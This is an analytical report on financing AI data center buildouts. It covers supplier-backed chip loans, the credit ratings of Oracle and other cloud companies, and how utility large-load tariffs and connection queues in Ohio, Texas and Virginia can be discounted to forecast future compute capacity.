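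For a compute forecast, it matters little whose credit backs a building, as long as that company can keep offering it. Broadcom is the company to watch for strain. Its maximum exposure on the June loan is $29 billion, and supporting all the senior debt in the October deal would raise the total to $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion that Broadcom itself owed in May. Moody's has warned that several large deals in quick succession could increase the company's financial risk.

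Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to provide more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Even if the October deal counts toward that goal, lenders have funded only about 3 gigawatts. At the June price, chips for 20 gigawatts would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom supported all of them on the same terms, it could be exposed to as much as $580 billion, minus whatever customers had repaid by then. Broadcom's operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to May.

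Broadcom would almost never have to pay the maximum, since it could sell the racks or find another customer. But it would have to pay a lot if AI companies stopped paying while used chips were cheap, and its own sales would probably be falling then. Telecom equipment suppliers had this problem when they lent to their customers around 2000. So forecasters should learn more from the next supplier deals than from the June loan. If lenders accept a growing unsupported share at similar rates, AI companies can keep expanding after Broadcom and Google reach their limits. If the unsupported share shrinks or its interest rate jumps, the 17 gigawatts that still lack funding are unlikely to arrive by 2028.

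## Credit ratings of cloud companies, data center projects and utilities

S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most credit ratings, and they change a rating far less often than traders reprice a bond. But fund rules and loan contracts refer to ratings directly, so a downgrade can cut a borrower off from lenders who would otherwise just have charged more interest. The agencies also publish forecasts of a borrower's spending and cash flow, which are useful for forecasting compute whatever the rating is.

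S&P and Fitch use the same letters, while Moody's writes BBB as Baa2 and BBB- as Baa3. Each rating has an outlook, and a negative one means the agency may cut the rating within about two years.

### Cloud companies

Agencies rate a whole company by judging how reliable its income is and comparing its debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion in May 2026 was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, while the ratio was below 1 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (Ranganathan, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*). *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA. Neoclouds usually have junk ratings because they have a lot of debt relative to their earnings and short track records.

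Leases make this comparison difficult. A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the building. Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion of future lease payments at five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not started, up from $231 billion a year earlier. That $662 billion equals 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, which includes leases already on the balance sheet. David Gonzales of Moody's told Fortune (2026) that the companies had not avoided a liability, because the leases will count once the buildings are available.

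Leases that have not yet started signal new capacity earlier than credit ratings do. Microsoft's commitments under such leases rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, 9fin reported, while its rating stayed at AAA.

S&P also considers leases that have not started. PPC Land (2026) reports that S&P added $260 billion of them to its calculation of Oracle's debt, along with $13 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for power. S&P must count most of the leases later, as they start, and at a discounted value. Oracle's EBITDA was about $30 billion, so adding the full amount at once would have put its ratio of debt to EBITDA above 13, but S&P's estimate for May was 3.6.

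If Oracle pays the $260 billion evenly over 17 years and S&P discounts the payments at 7%, they are worth about $150 billion today, more than all the debt Oracle reported in May. Even with no new borrowing, Oracle would need EBITDA of about $62 billion, twice its current level, to keep its debt plus the discounted payments at 4.5 times EBITDA.

### Data center projects

An agency rates an SPV mainly on whoever has promised to pay it, because rent is usually its only income. Suppose the tenant has a 5% chance of defaulting each year and the company providing the backstop has a 0.2% chance. If the defaults are unrelated, both happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the backstop company defaults only when the tenant does, both happen once in 500 years. Either way, the lenders' risk is no greater than the backstop company's own, so agencies can rate the debt investment grade even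 if the tenant's own rating would be lower. The ratings on Anthropic's chip loan therefore mostly reflect Broadcom's creditworthiness.

The SPV's property can also support the rating. S&P Global Ratings (2024) sets out a method for rating bonds backed by income from operating data centers. If the SPV owns the buildings, the bonds also benefit from the proceeds of selling them. The method does not suit construction loans, because a building under construction has no income yet. S&P Global gives a rule of thumb of three dollars of equipment for every dollar spent on a data center building. An SPV that owns only the building therefore holds about a quarter of the investment, though the building keeps its value longer than the equipment.

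Rating agencies also have to decide whether to count a guarantee as part of the guarantor's debt. IFR reported that S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for its guarantee of the Hyperion campus's value, because an appraisal put the campus well above the guaranteed amount. Meta could give several such guarantees without affecting its rating. But if a glut of data centers pushed appraisals down, S&P might add several guarantees to Meta's debt at once, just as lenders were becoming more cautious.

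### Utilities

Data centers also depend on utilities, which borrow to build power plants and grid connections. Moody's published method for rating regulated utilities gives half the weight to regulation, including whether the utility can recover its costs from customers. Financial ratios, mostly cash flow compared with debt, get 40%, and business diversity gets 10%.

A large data center can weaken a utility's credit ratios before it improves them. Suppose a utility has $20 billion of debt and $3.2 billion of yearly cash flow, so its ratio of cash flow to debt is 16%. It borrows $2 billion toward a power plant for one data center campus, and the ratio falls to 14.5%. If the campus then pays enough for its power to add $500 million to yearly cash flow, the ratio would rise to about 17%. If the campus never opens, the utility has to either accept the lower ratio or persuade its regulator to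 let it charge other customers for the plant.

Utilities and regulators consider the credit of data center operators. According to Milwaukee NNS, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator in 2026 over new credit requirements for data center operators in We Energies' territory, a few weeks before S&P downgraded Oracle. Where a customer's deposit depends on its credit rating, a downgrade also makes the power connection more expensive.

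### Oracle's fall to BBB-

S&P and Moody's both gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025. S&P expected Oracle to have capex of nearly $27 billion and free cash flow of about $1 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in May 2026. In September 2025 Moody's warned about the risks in $300 billion of new AI contracts but did not change its rating, according to Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025). Oracle's free cash flow for fiscal 2026 was nearly -$24 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026).

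On July 9, 2026, S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook, saying it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost. It had forecast fiscal 2027 capex of $60 billion, but Oracle was now planning $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P also expected cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028, which would leave steady software income as a smaller share of revenue.

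OpenAI was another reason, because it accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. Oracle's leases last 15 to 19 years and its customer contracts last up to five years, a mismatch that S&P analyst Andrew Chang called an "absolutely key risk". If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and might have to find other tenants on worse terms.

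The three agencies disagree about how much debt Oracle can carry.

| | S&P | Moody's | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in November 2026 | BBB-, stable | Baa2, negative | BBB, stable |
| Steps above junk | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Debt-to-EBITDA ratio | Would consider a cut if it stays above 4.5 | Could approach 5 temporarily | Would consider a cut if it stays above 3.5, or above 4 with rent |

The ratios are not directly comparable because each agency adjusts debt and earnings in its own way. *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Fitch expected its ratio for Oracle to approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and then fall meaningfully. Fitch and Moody's kept their ratings unchanged on November 2, 2026, as Oracle sold more shares and bonds.

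S&P expects Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA to peak at 4.4 over fiscal 2027 and 2028, 0.1 below the limit above which it could cut the company's rating. That leaves room for $3 billion of unplanned debt if EBITDA is $30 billion, or $5 billion if it is $50 billion. Oracle's capex could overrun by only 3% to 5% before the company had to sell shares, collect more from customers in advance or risk a junk rating. S&P could also cut the rating if it stops expecting Oracle to have positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029 or takes a negative view of the AI industry.

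Some critics think S&P should already have rated Oracle as junk. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, notes that S&P expected Oracle's debt to rise 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs to rise only 271%. These figures imply that Oracle's average interest rate would fall 28% while its credit was getting worse. Timing may explain part of the gap, because money borrowed late in a year adds little to that year's interest. The stronger objection is that S&P conceded that Oracle's current figures were below investment grade, but kept the rating because it expected the contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. The rating therefore depends largely on a forecast that AI customers will keep paying.

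### What the agencies expect Oracle to build

S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending from $60 billion to as much as $95 billion, but the implied increase in compute is smaller than the extra $35 billion suggests. S&P attributed most of the increase to higher component costs and new contracts. If costs rose by 17%, Bernstein's estimate of the increase from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, about $10 billion of the extra spending would cover higher prices. Because Oracle rents most of its new buildings, the other $25 billion would mostly buy equipment, enough for about 0.6 gigawatts of servers at Bernstein's price for the racks.

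The agencies expect Oracle's heaviest spending to end in about two years. Fitch expects Oracle's capex to fall significantly in fiscal 2029 and 2030 and its free cash flow to become clearly positive in fiscal 2029, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). S&P projects a deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, Vandit P reports on BondbloX. Koharki says S&P's projections turn positive in 2028. These two accounts of S&P's projections differ less than they appear to, because Oracle's fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028.

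Oracle expects its cash and the money it raised in November to last until the buildout can pay for itself in fiscal 2029, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). It had more than $37 billion of cash and securities, and the November sale added about $20 billion, for a total of roughly $57 billion. S&P's projections leave about $62 billion of deficits to cover after the $5.4 billion Oracle used in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, so the plan works only if the deficits are somewhat smaller than S&P expected in July. The first quarter was encouraging because Oracle used only 13% of the deficit S&P had forecast for the year, but its capex of $28.5 billion, reported by 中财网, was already 30% of the top of its guidance.

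Free cash flow figures from different agencies may not be comparable. *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* gives a figure of -$5.1 billion for the year to May 2025, while S&P called the same year's cash flow modestly positive. Oracle paid $4.7 billion in dividends that year, so Moody's probably subtracts them. Moody's figure for the year to August 2026 was -$35 billion, and comparing that with S&P's numbers would overstate how quickly Oracle's cash flow was getting worse.

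S&P's forecasts for the whole sector have also been too low. Earlier in 2026, it expected capex at the five largest cloud companies to reach $1 trillion by 2029, according to The Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). By August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast more than $1.3 trillion by 2027 for a group that also included SpaceX. Adding SpaceX explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it, since other analysts expected the original five to spend $1.08 trillion in 2027.

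The August release describes a general assumption in S&P's models that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028. The companies' ratings depend heavily on this assumption, because their cash flow can recover on schedule only if something like this happens. The assumption is weak evidence that construction will slow in 2028, because S&P has previously underestimated how much the companies would plan to spend.

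### What changes below BBB-

A company that falls from investment grade to junk is called a fallen angel. Many funds then have to sell its bonds because they can hold only investment-grade bonds or follow an index that excludes junk. Bloomberg's main US corporate index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. If S&P alone cut Oracle to BB+, the middle rating would still be BBB and the bonds would stay in the index. They would leave only if Moody's or Fitch also cut Oracle by two steps. Morgan Stanley's Lindsay Tyler said in the summer of 2026 that a second low BBB rating for Oracle was possible by the end of the year, and called a fall to junk a medium-term risk.

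If Oracle were downgraded to junk, the junk market would struggle to absorb its $117 billion of index bonds. Many pension funds and insurers limit each company to 2% to 3% of their holdings. If junk-bond funds did the same, they would need combined assets of $3.9 trillion to $5.9 trillion to hold these bonds, far more than the whole US junk market. The price would have to fall far enough to attract other buyers, and Oracle would probably find it hard to sell new bonds in the meantime.

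A downgrade to junk would have a larger effect on how much Oracle could borrow than on the interest rate it paid. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports that the bonds Oracle sold in November carry interest rates of 7.000% to 8.650%, and yields of 7% to 8% were already normal for junk bonds. Oracle sold the shares at 11.2% below their last closing price. Some short-term borrowing had also become more difficult, because the July downgrade lowered the rating on Oracle's commercial paper (short-term debt that companies sell to investors) to A-3, and few investors buy paper with that rating.

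A downgrade can affect particular projects through their debt contracts. The terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan campus, and the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line, depend explicitly on Oracle's rating. If a downgrade raised the interest rate on both by one percentage point, the extra cost would be $240 million a year, or about 0.3% of Oracle's planned capex, which is too little to stop construction by itself.

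A larger effect could come through landlords that have not yet borrowed. Oracle's $260 billion of unstarted leases is about $15 billion a year over 17 years. Repaying a $14 billion construction loan for a gigawatt of server power at Lake Mariner's 7.75% interest rate costs about $1.5 billion a year over the same period. The leases could pay for at most about 10 gigawatts, and fewer once landlords cover running costs and make a profit. Many of these buildings already have financing, so a junk rating would threaten only the rest. Some lenders may also pull out well before a downgrade. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had left a $10 billion Oracle project over Oracle's debt and spending, although Blue Owl said the debt was unrelated to its decision.

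### Do ratings lag the market?

Most research finds that markets expect downgrades before agencies announce them. *The relationship between credit default swap spreads, bond yields, and credit rating announcements* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2004) compared credit default swap (CDS) prices from 1998 to 2002 with Moody's announcements. Prices rose before downgrades, negative outlooks and reviews for downgrade. Only the reviews had a significant effect on prices when Moody's announced them.

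They also found that 42.6% of downgrades came from the quarter of cases in which CDS prices had risen most. This signal is useful but far from conclusive, because most companies with sharply rising CDS prices kept their ratings. If 5% of all companies are downgraded in some period, the chance for a company in that top quarter is about 8.5%.

Later work mostly agrees. *Informational efficiency of credit default swap and stock markets* (Norden and Weber, 2004) found that the credit default swap (CDS) and stock markets both anticipated downgrades and reviews by all three agencies, and that reviews by S&P and Moody's moved prices most. *Do Credit Default Swaps Mitigate the Impact of Credit Rating Downgrades?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2019) found that a company's share price reacted 44% to 52% less to a downgrade if investors could trade CDS on its debt. Share prices still moved somewhat,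 so markets had not fully anticipated the downgrades.

Oracle's downgrade fits this pattern, but its change of outlook does not. The cost of insuring its debt rose between June 2025 and late July 2026, and 92% of that rise had happened by late March, more than three months before S&P downgraded the company. The cost then fell for a while before rising again, so the downgrade may have had a larger effect than the remaining 8% suggests. But the agencies gave Oracle negative outlooks in July 2025, about two months before hyperscaler bond spreads began to widen.

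Oracle's outlook worsened because it was building more than it could pay for, and its planned capex more than tripled over the next year, so that warning was not a sign of less compute. In December 2026, when Oracle's CDS price was at its record, BriefTea still listed S&P's rating as BBB-. Investors may have been anticipating another downgrade, though hedging probably accounted for some of the price.

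Rating changes usually add little to what CDS prices already show a forecaster, except when an agency puts a company on review. The limits that agencies publish are more useful, because forecasters can use them to estimate how much more a company can borrow before some of its lenders have to stop lending. For Oracle, that amount was about $3 billion to $5 billion in the summer of 2026. A forecast of Oracle's 2028 capex should therefore depend on how many shares the company can sell and how much customers will pay in advance. The other large hyperscalers' ratings are so far above junk that they put almost no limit on construction over the next three years.

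## Utility power contracts and connection queues

A utility may need years to connect a large data center, even if the company building it has a AAA credit rating. Utilities ask data center customers for commitments long before they deliver any power, and the later commitments put far more money at risk than the early ones. A forecaster who knows what stage each project has reached can use a utility's customer list to estimate roughly how much capacity will be running each year.

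### From an inquiry to a live connection

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page sets out the steps for new data centers of 25 megawatts or more in the utility's territory, which covers much of central and southern Ohio. A developer starts with a non-binding inquiry and can then request a load study, in which the utility's engineers work out what equipment the site would need. To get a study, the developer must own, lease or hold an option on the land, specify the final load, and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. The utility aims to finish the study within 45 days, or 60 if the site also needs upgrades to regional transmission lines.

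The utility then offers two contracts, which the developer has 60 days to sign. Under the letter of agreement, a developer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, repays everything the utility has spent on the connection. The electric service agreement covers the years after the power comes on. It sets the contract capacity (the amount of power the customer has reserved) and the minimum the customer must pay for it. Once the lines and substations are ready, the utility energizes the site, or switches on the connection.

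| Stage | What the developer has committed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Nothing | The developer builds elsewhere or not at all |
| Load study | Control of the land and a fee of up to $100,000 | The connection is too slow or expensive, and the developer doesn't sign |
| Signed agreements | Construction costs and about 12 years of minimum payments | Grid equipment or the building is late, or the tenant can't pay |
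| Energized | Minimum payments have begun | The customer fills the building slowly |

The last stage can include a lot of unused capacity. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, separates sites approved to connect from those already operating. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) measures operating sites by the most power each has ever drawn. In April 2026 these peaks totaled 5.9 gigawatts, and another 3.2 gigawatts was approved but not yet operating, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. About 65% of the approved load was therefore operating, though some of the remaining sites had probably been approved recently.

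### Why connection queues overstate future load

A connection queue is a utility's or grid operator's list of customers asking for power. Joining one is very cheap compared with building a data center. A developer that wants a single one-gigawatt site could pay $1 million in total for studies at ten sites, about 0.003% of the data center's $30 billion cost. This is sensible when nobody knows which utility can deliver power soonest. But if each utility counts its own request, the queues will show ten gigawatts of demand for a one-gigawatt project.

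Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many Texas requests as "phantom" loads from hyperscalers comparing several sites. Other applicants hope to secure land with a power connection and sell it to someone who will build. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, told investors in November 2026 that speculation by developers had inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas.

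The Texas connection queue grew from 226 gigawatts in late 2025 to 438 in June 2026 and about 474 in August. Data centers made up roughly 90% of the queue in both June and August. The state's record demand, set in July 2026, was 91.1 gigawatts. At Bernstein's price of about $47 billion per gigawatt, building all the data centers in the August queue would cost about $20 trillion, almost 19 times what analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend on capex in 2027.

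Of the 445.8 gigawatts in the queue in April, 321 gigawatts, or 72%, had barely started the process and had no studies on file with ERCOT. Jeff Billo, the ERCOT vice president in charge of connections, told its board in June that ERCOT had only minimal information on many requests, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

Power plants that apply for grid connections show a similar pattern. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that developers had built only 13% of the plants that applied between 2000 and 2020. Power plants have different economics from data centers, so the 13% shows only that most early applications can fail.

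### A large-load tariff, clause by clause

A large-load tariff is a utility's set of rules and prices for very large customers. Regulators want these tariffs mainly to protect other customers from the cost of a data center that never opens. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) adopted terms from a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. The tariff took effect on July 23.

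The example below is a one-gigawatt data center that takes the longest ramp-up the tariff allows and pays an illustrative $8 per kilowatt of demand each month. The actual rate changes over time, and all the dollar figures would change in proportion to it.

**Minimum payment.** A customer this large pays for at least 85% of its contract capacity, even if it uses no power. The minimum under the previous tariff was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. For the example customer, the new minimum is 850 megawatts, or $6.8 million a month. Smaller customers have lower minimums, such as 72.5% for a 50-megawatt site. A customer must also pay for at least 85% of its highest monthly demand in the past 11 months, if that is more than its minimum.

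**Ramp-up period and contract length.** The customer has up to four years to reach full capacity. Its contract capacity must be at least 50% of the total in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth. The contract then runs for another eight years. Minimum payments on 85% of each year's capacity total about $885 million over the 12 years.

The customer can leave early only after completing five years at full capacity, and must then pay an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges, about $245 million here. The contract has exactly three years left at that point, so the fee equals the minimum payments the customer would owe by staying. Leaving early therefore gives the customer almost no discount, and a forecaster can treat the agreement as a 12-year commitment.

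A customer that needs less power can ask the utility to move up to 25% of its contract capacity to another data center, which must accept the same terms. The two companies can't pay each other more than the transfer costs, so speculators have little chance of profiting by reserving power and reselling it.

At signing, the customer must provide a guarantee or collateral equal to half the total minimum charges, about $443 million here. The customer is exempt if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and has more than ten times the required collateral in cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would easily meet both tests for one site. Oracle, rated BBB-, would have to provide the $443 million. A neocloud could avoid this requirement if a financial sponsor that meets the tests co-signs the contract, much as Google's support helped Fluidstack's landlords borrow.

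These clauses make a signed contract a better signal than an announcement, which a company can drop at almost no cost. Suppose a developer thinks it has a probability p of building, that a secured connection is worth V if it builds, and that it loses K if it doesn't. Signing makes sense when pV > (1 − p)K, which means

p > K / (V + K)

If a connection is worth $1 billion and the developer would lose only a $100,000 study fee by not building, it should apply even with a 0.02% chance of building. If it would lose the full $885 million, it should sign only if the chance is above 47%. Where scarce power makes a connection worth $5 billion, that threshold drops to 15%. A contract is therefore weaker evidence that a project will be built where power is scarcer, although few developers would sign at the minimum odds.

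The filter also works less well on the largest companies. The $885 million is only 2% to 3% of the cost of building and equipping the data center, so a hyperscaler that changes its mind can afford to abandon the project. The contract is strongest as evidence that the customer is not a speculator.

### How requests fell in Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center customers in central Ohio in March 2023 because it lacked the transmission capacity to serve them. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers were asking for 30 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. This was about three times the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers, which the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) gives as 8 to 10.5 gigawatts in recent years.

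Once the tariff was in force, customers had 45 days to request a study and pay for it. They requested studies for 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. By February 2026, customers had signed contracts for only 5.6 gigawatts. The widely reported fall from 30 gigawatts to 13 therefore covers only the study requests, which required customers to put up no more than $100,000 per site. About 43% of the load remained after that step, and about 43% of that remained after the second, when customers had to commit to years of payments.

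AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, which its data center director described to E&E News as "tire kickers." The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the utility's figures were inflated from the beginning. Both explanations imply that the 30-gigawatt queue was a poor forecast. They differ on how much credit the tariff deserves, since a list built up during a two-year moratorium would have contained many abandoned plans anyway.

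A general fall in demand for AI data centers is an unlikely cause. The Texas queue almost doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, and Lutz (2026), in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*, reports growing contracts in the Southeast. Some developers may have moved their projects from Ohio to places with easier terms. Others may have wanted to sign, but the grid could not serve them soon enough, since three-quarters of the load in the studies was in congested central Ohio. The 5.6 gigawatts therefore reflects both how much power customers wanted and how much the utility could offer, which makes Ohio an imperfect natural experiment.

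The disappearance of 24 gigawatts from Ohio's queue means very little for a national forecast of compute. If the projects were duplicates or speculative, nobody was going to build them, and if they moved to another state, the compute will still exist.

### Texas sorts its queue

Texas used to study large connection requests one at a time, and each new project could make the studies of earlier ones obsolete. In June 2026 its regulator approved a process called Batch Zero, which studies eligible sites of 75 megawatts or more together. ERCOT (2026) describes three categories: base load, which keeps the capacity allocated in earlier studies; studied load, which may receive all, part or none of the capacity requested; and excluded load, which has to wait for a later batch. In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) expected a little over 100 of roughly 450 gigawatts to qualify as base or studied load.

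Qualifying does not yet require much money. In spring 2027, developers in Batch Zero will learn how much power they can have, and under the current plan they must provide financial security and prove control of their sites by June. The final transmission plan should follow in the fall. The timetable could slip because of an audit of data center projects that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August 2026. The audit held up connections, and ERCOT's classifications remain conditional until it ends.

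The sorting has already changed the state's official forecast. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives preliminary peaks of 278 gigawatts in 2029 and 368 in 2032, based on what utilities had submitted. ERCOT thought these were too high and offered the regulator two corrections, one using the share of past computing projects that had opened when expected and the other using Batch Zero. The regulator chose to count Batch Zero base load. This number will be firmer, but it could be too low for the later years because it will leave out studied load that may well connect by 2032.

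The categories differ greatly in size at Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area. At the end of September, it had requests for 293 gigawatts of data centers and 19 gigawatts of other large loads. It submitted 45 gigawatts to Batch Zero, of which ERCOT conditionally classified 24 as base load and 21 as studied load. Sites already energized account for 10 gigawatts of the base load. That figure probably counts their full approved capacity, since in April operating sites across the state had drawn only 5.9 gigawatts. The other 14 gigawatts of base load is less than 5% of Oncor's requests and is the best starting point for estimating how much new load Oncor will connect over the next two or three years.

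CenterPoint, the Houston utility, expected about 14 gigawatts to be eligible for Batch Zero and its total load to grow 50% by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas reported 41 gigawatts of "contracted" additions through 2030, which alone would raise the state's record demand by 45%. Its criteria, as listed by Data Center Frontier, include proof of financial capability, money for construction and disclosure of overlapping requests, but the list has no equivalent to Ohio's 12 years of minimum payments. A forecaster should therefore check what a utility means by "contracted" before applying the same discount to two states.

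Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* describes a July 2026 proposal in Texas that would stop utilities from spreading the cost of connecting new large customers across everyone's transmission rates. If the regulator adopts it, developers will have more to lose by signing, so Texas contracts will become better evidence of future AI compute.

### PJM and Virginia

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Each year its member utilities report the large loads they expect, and PJM uses these reports to adjust its forecast. In one submission, AEP, the parent of AEP Ohio, requested additions of 8.1 gigawatts by 2029 and 17.9 gigawatts by 2030. AEP attributed the 2030 jump mostly to customers in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan who wanted to sign contracts but could not yet because of capacity limits. More than half of the 2030 figure was therefore much less certain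 than load under signed contracts.

AEP made its next submission in September 2025, before any Ohio customer had signed under the new tariff. AEP (2025) included Ohio projects that had requested a study and paid the fee by September 8. The manufacturers' association complained that the 13-gigawatt figure was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Both sides have money at stake, since AEP Ohio earns a return on the lines it builds and manufacturers pay more for power when PJM buys generating capacity for data centers that may never open. Even after subtracting 3.3 gigawatts, the figure would have been about 70% higher than the amount customers had signed for by February 2026.

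AEP Ohio says PJM's transmission planning will now use the load under signed contracts. PJM's forecasts for Ohio could therefore fall without anyone canceling a data center. In that case, the drop would not be a sign of weaker AI investment.

Dominion Energy serves the world's largest concentration of data centers, in northern Virginia, and reports data center capacity by contract stage. Customers first sign a letter authorizing Dominion to engineer a substation, then one authorizing construction, and finally an electric service agreement. Capacity moving from one stage to the next is more informative than growth in the total, which includes projects that may never get past engineering. Customers become responsible for much larger costs once they authorize construction.

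Virginia has also made it more expensive to sign a power contract. EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, listed Dominion among the utilities proposing special terms for large loads in 2025. That November the State Corporation Commission, the state's regulator, approved 14-year contracts for customers of 25 megawatts or more. These customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their generation capacity. In August 2026 the commission ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to the data centers that cause them (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). The commission may later extend the rule to equipment farther from the site.

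### Discounting a pipeline by stage

A forecaster can convert a utility's pipeline into expected load by giving each project a chance of opening, a year when it is due to open and a path to full use:

Expected load in year t = Σ_s p_s × Σ_v G_sv × r_(t−v+1)

Here G_sv is the capacity at stage s that is due to open in year v, p_s is the chance that a project at that stage opens, and r is the share of capacity that a site uses in its first, second and later years.

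Suppose a utility has a pipeline of 32 gigawatts at the end of 2026, with 4 gigawatts under signed agreements, 8 in load studies and 20 in inquiries. Judging by Ohio's experience, 43% of inquiries reach a study and 43% of studies lead to a contract. No one can yet measure how many signed projects open, because AEP Ohio's customers signed the first contracts under the tariff too recently. The example assumes 75%, which gives a project in study a 32% chance of opening (0.43 × 0.75) and an inquiry a 14% chance (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.75). For r, the example uses the tariff's minimum ramp of 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%.

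| Stage | Due to open | Chance of opening | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, 4 GW | 1 GW in 2027, 1.5 in 2028, 1.5 in 2029 | 75% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| In study, 8 GW | 3 GW in 2029, 5 in 2030 | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Inquiry, 20 GW | 5 GW in 2030, 15 later | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Expected load, GW | | | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

For example, the signed projects in 2029 contribute 0.75 × (1 × 0.80 + 1.5 × 0.65 + 1.5 × 0.50), or 1.9 gigawatts. Developers plan to open 17 gigawatts by the end of 2030, but the expected load that year is about a quarter of that.

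The inquiries make up most of the pipeline but hardly affect the estimates. Oncor submitted only about 14% of its requests to Batch Zero, while 43% of Ohio's queue reached a study. Using 14% instead of 43% would lower the 2030 estimate from 4.1 to 3.9 gigawatts and leave the earlier years unchanged.

Opening dates affect the forecast more than the odds of cancellation do. If every project opened a year late, the expected load in 2029 would fall from 2.4 gigawatts to 1.1. Lowering the chance that a signed project opens from 75% to 50% would reduce it only to 1.6. Utilities are cautious about opening dates. AEP Ohio, for example, gives customers a good-faith estimate of when service will begin and warns that regional transmission work may depend on factors outside its control. Forecasters would gain more from checking whether substations and buildings are on schedule than from refining the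 odds of cancellation.

The result is an average, so it can hide large risks. If one AI company is the tenant behind all 4 gigawatts of signed projects, either nearly all of them or almost none will probably go ahead. Adding up several utilities may also count the same demand more than once, since one developer's projects may appear in more than one study queue. Signed agreements are much less likely to be duplicates, because the developer would owe minimum payments on both sites.

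### What power contracts leave out

Data centers that generate their own power can be missing from these figures. According to the American Public Power Association, Texas sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process. Other sites use both grid power and their own generation. A one-gigawatt campus with 600 megawatts of its own gas turbines might request only 400 megawatts from the grid, so its request would reflect less than half its size.

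A grid connection can also make a site look more certain than it is. AEP (2026) announced in March that SB Energy would pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and that power should begin flowing to its PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio in 2029. This is a larger financial commitment than campus press releases usually include, though it still needed approval. Even if work on the lines progresses, the campus may not have enough electricity, because it also needs the gas plant that had no financing in September.

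Utilities often announce a total for contracted load without naming the customers or publishing the terms of each contract. Southern Company's 17 gigawatts is a partial exception, because one of its largest projects is known to be a 3.2-gigawatt OpenAI data center near Savannah, Georgia. The contract for that site lets the utility call for reductions of up to 1 gigawatt when grid demand peaks, so the data center may not always be able to run all its chips. A forecaster who knew only the total would not know that OpenAI will use some of the power or that the utility can call on it to use less.

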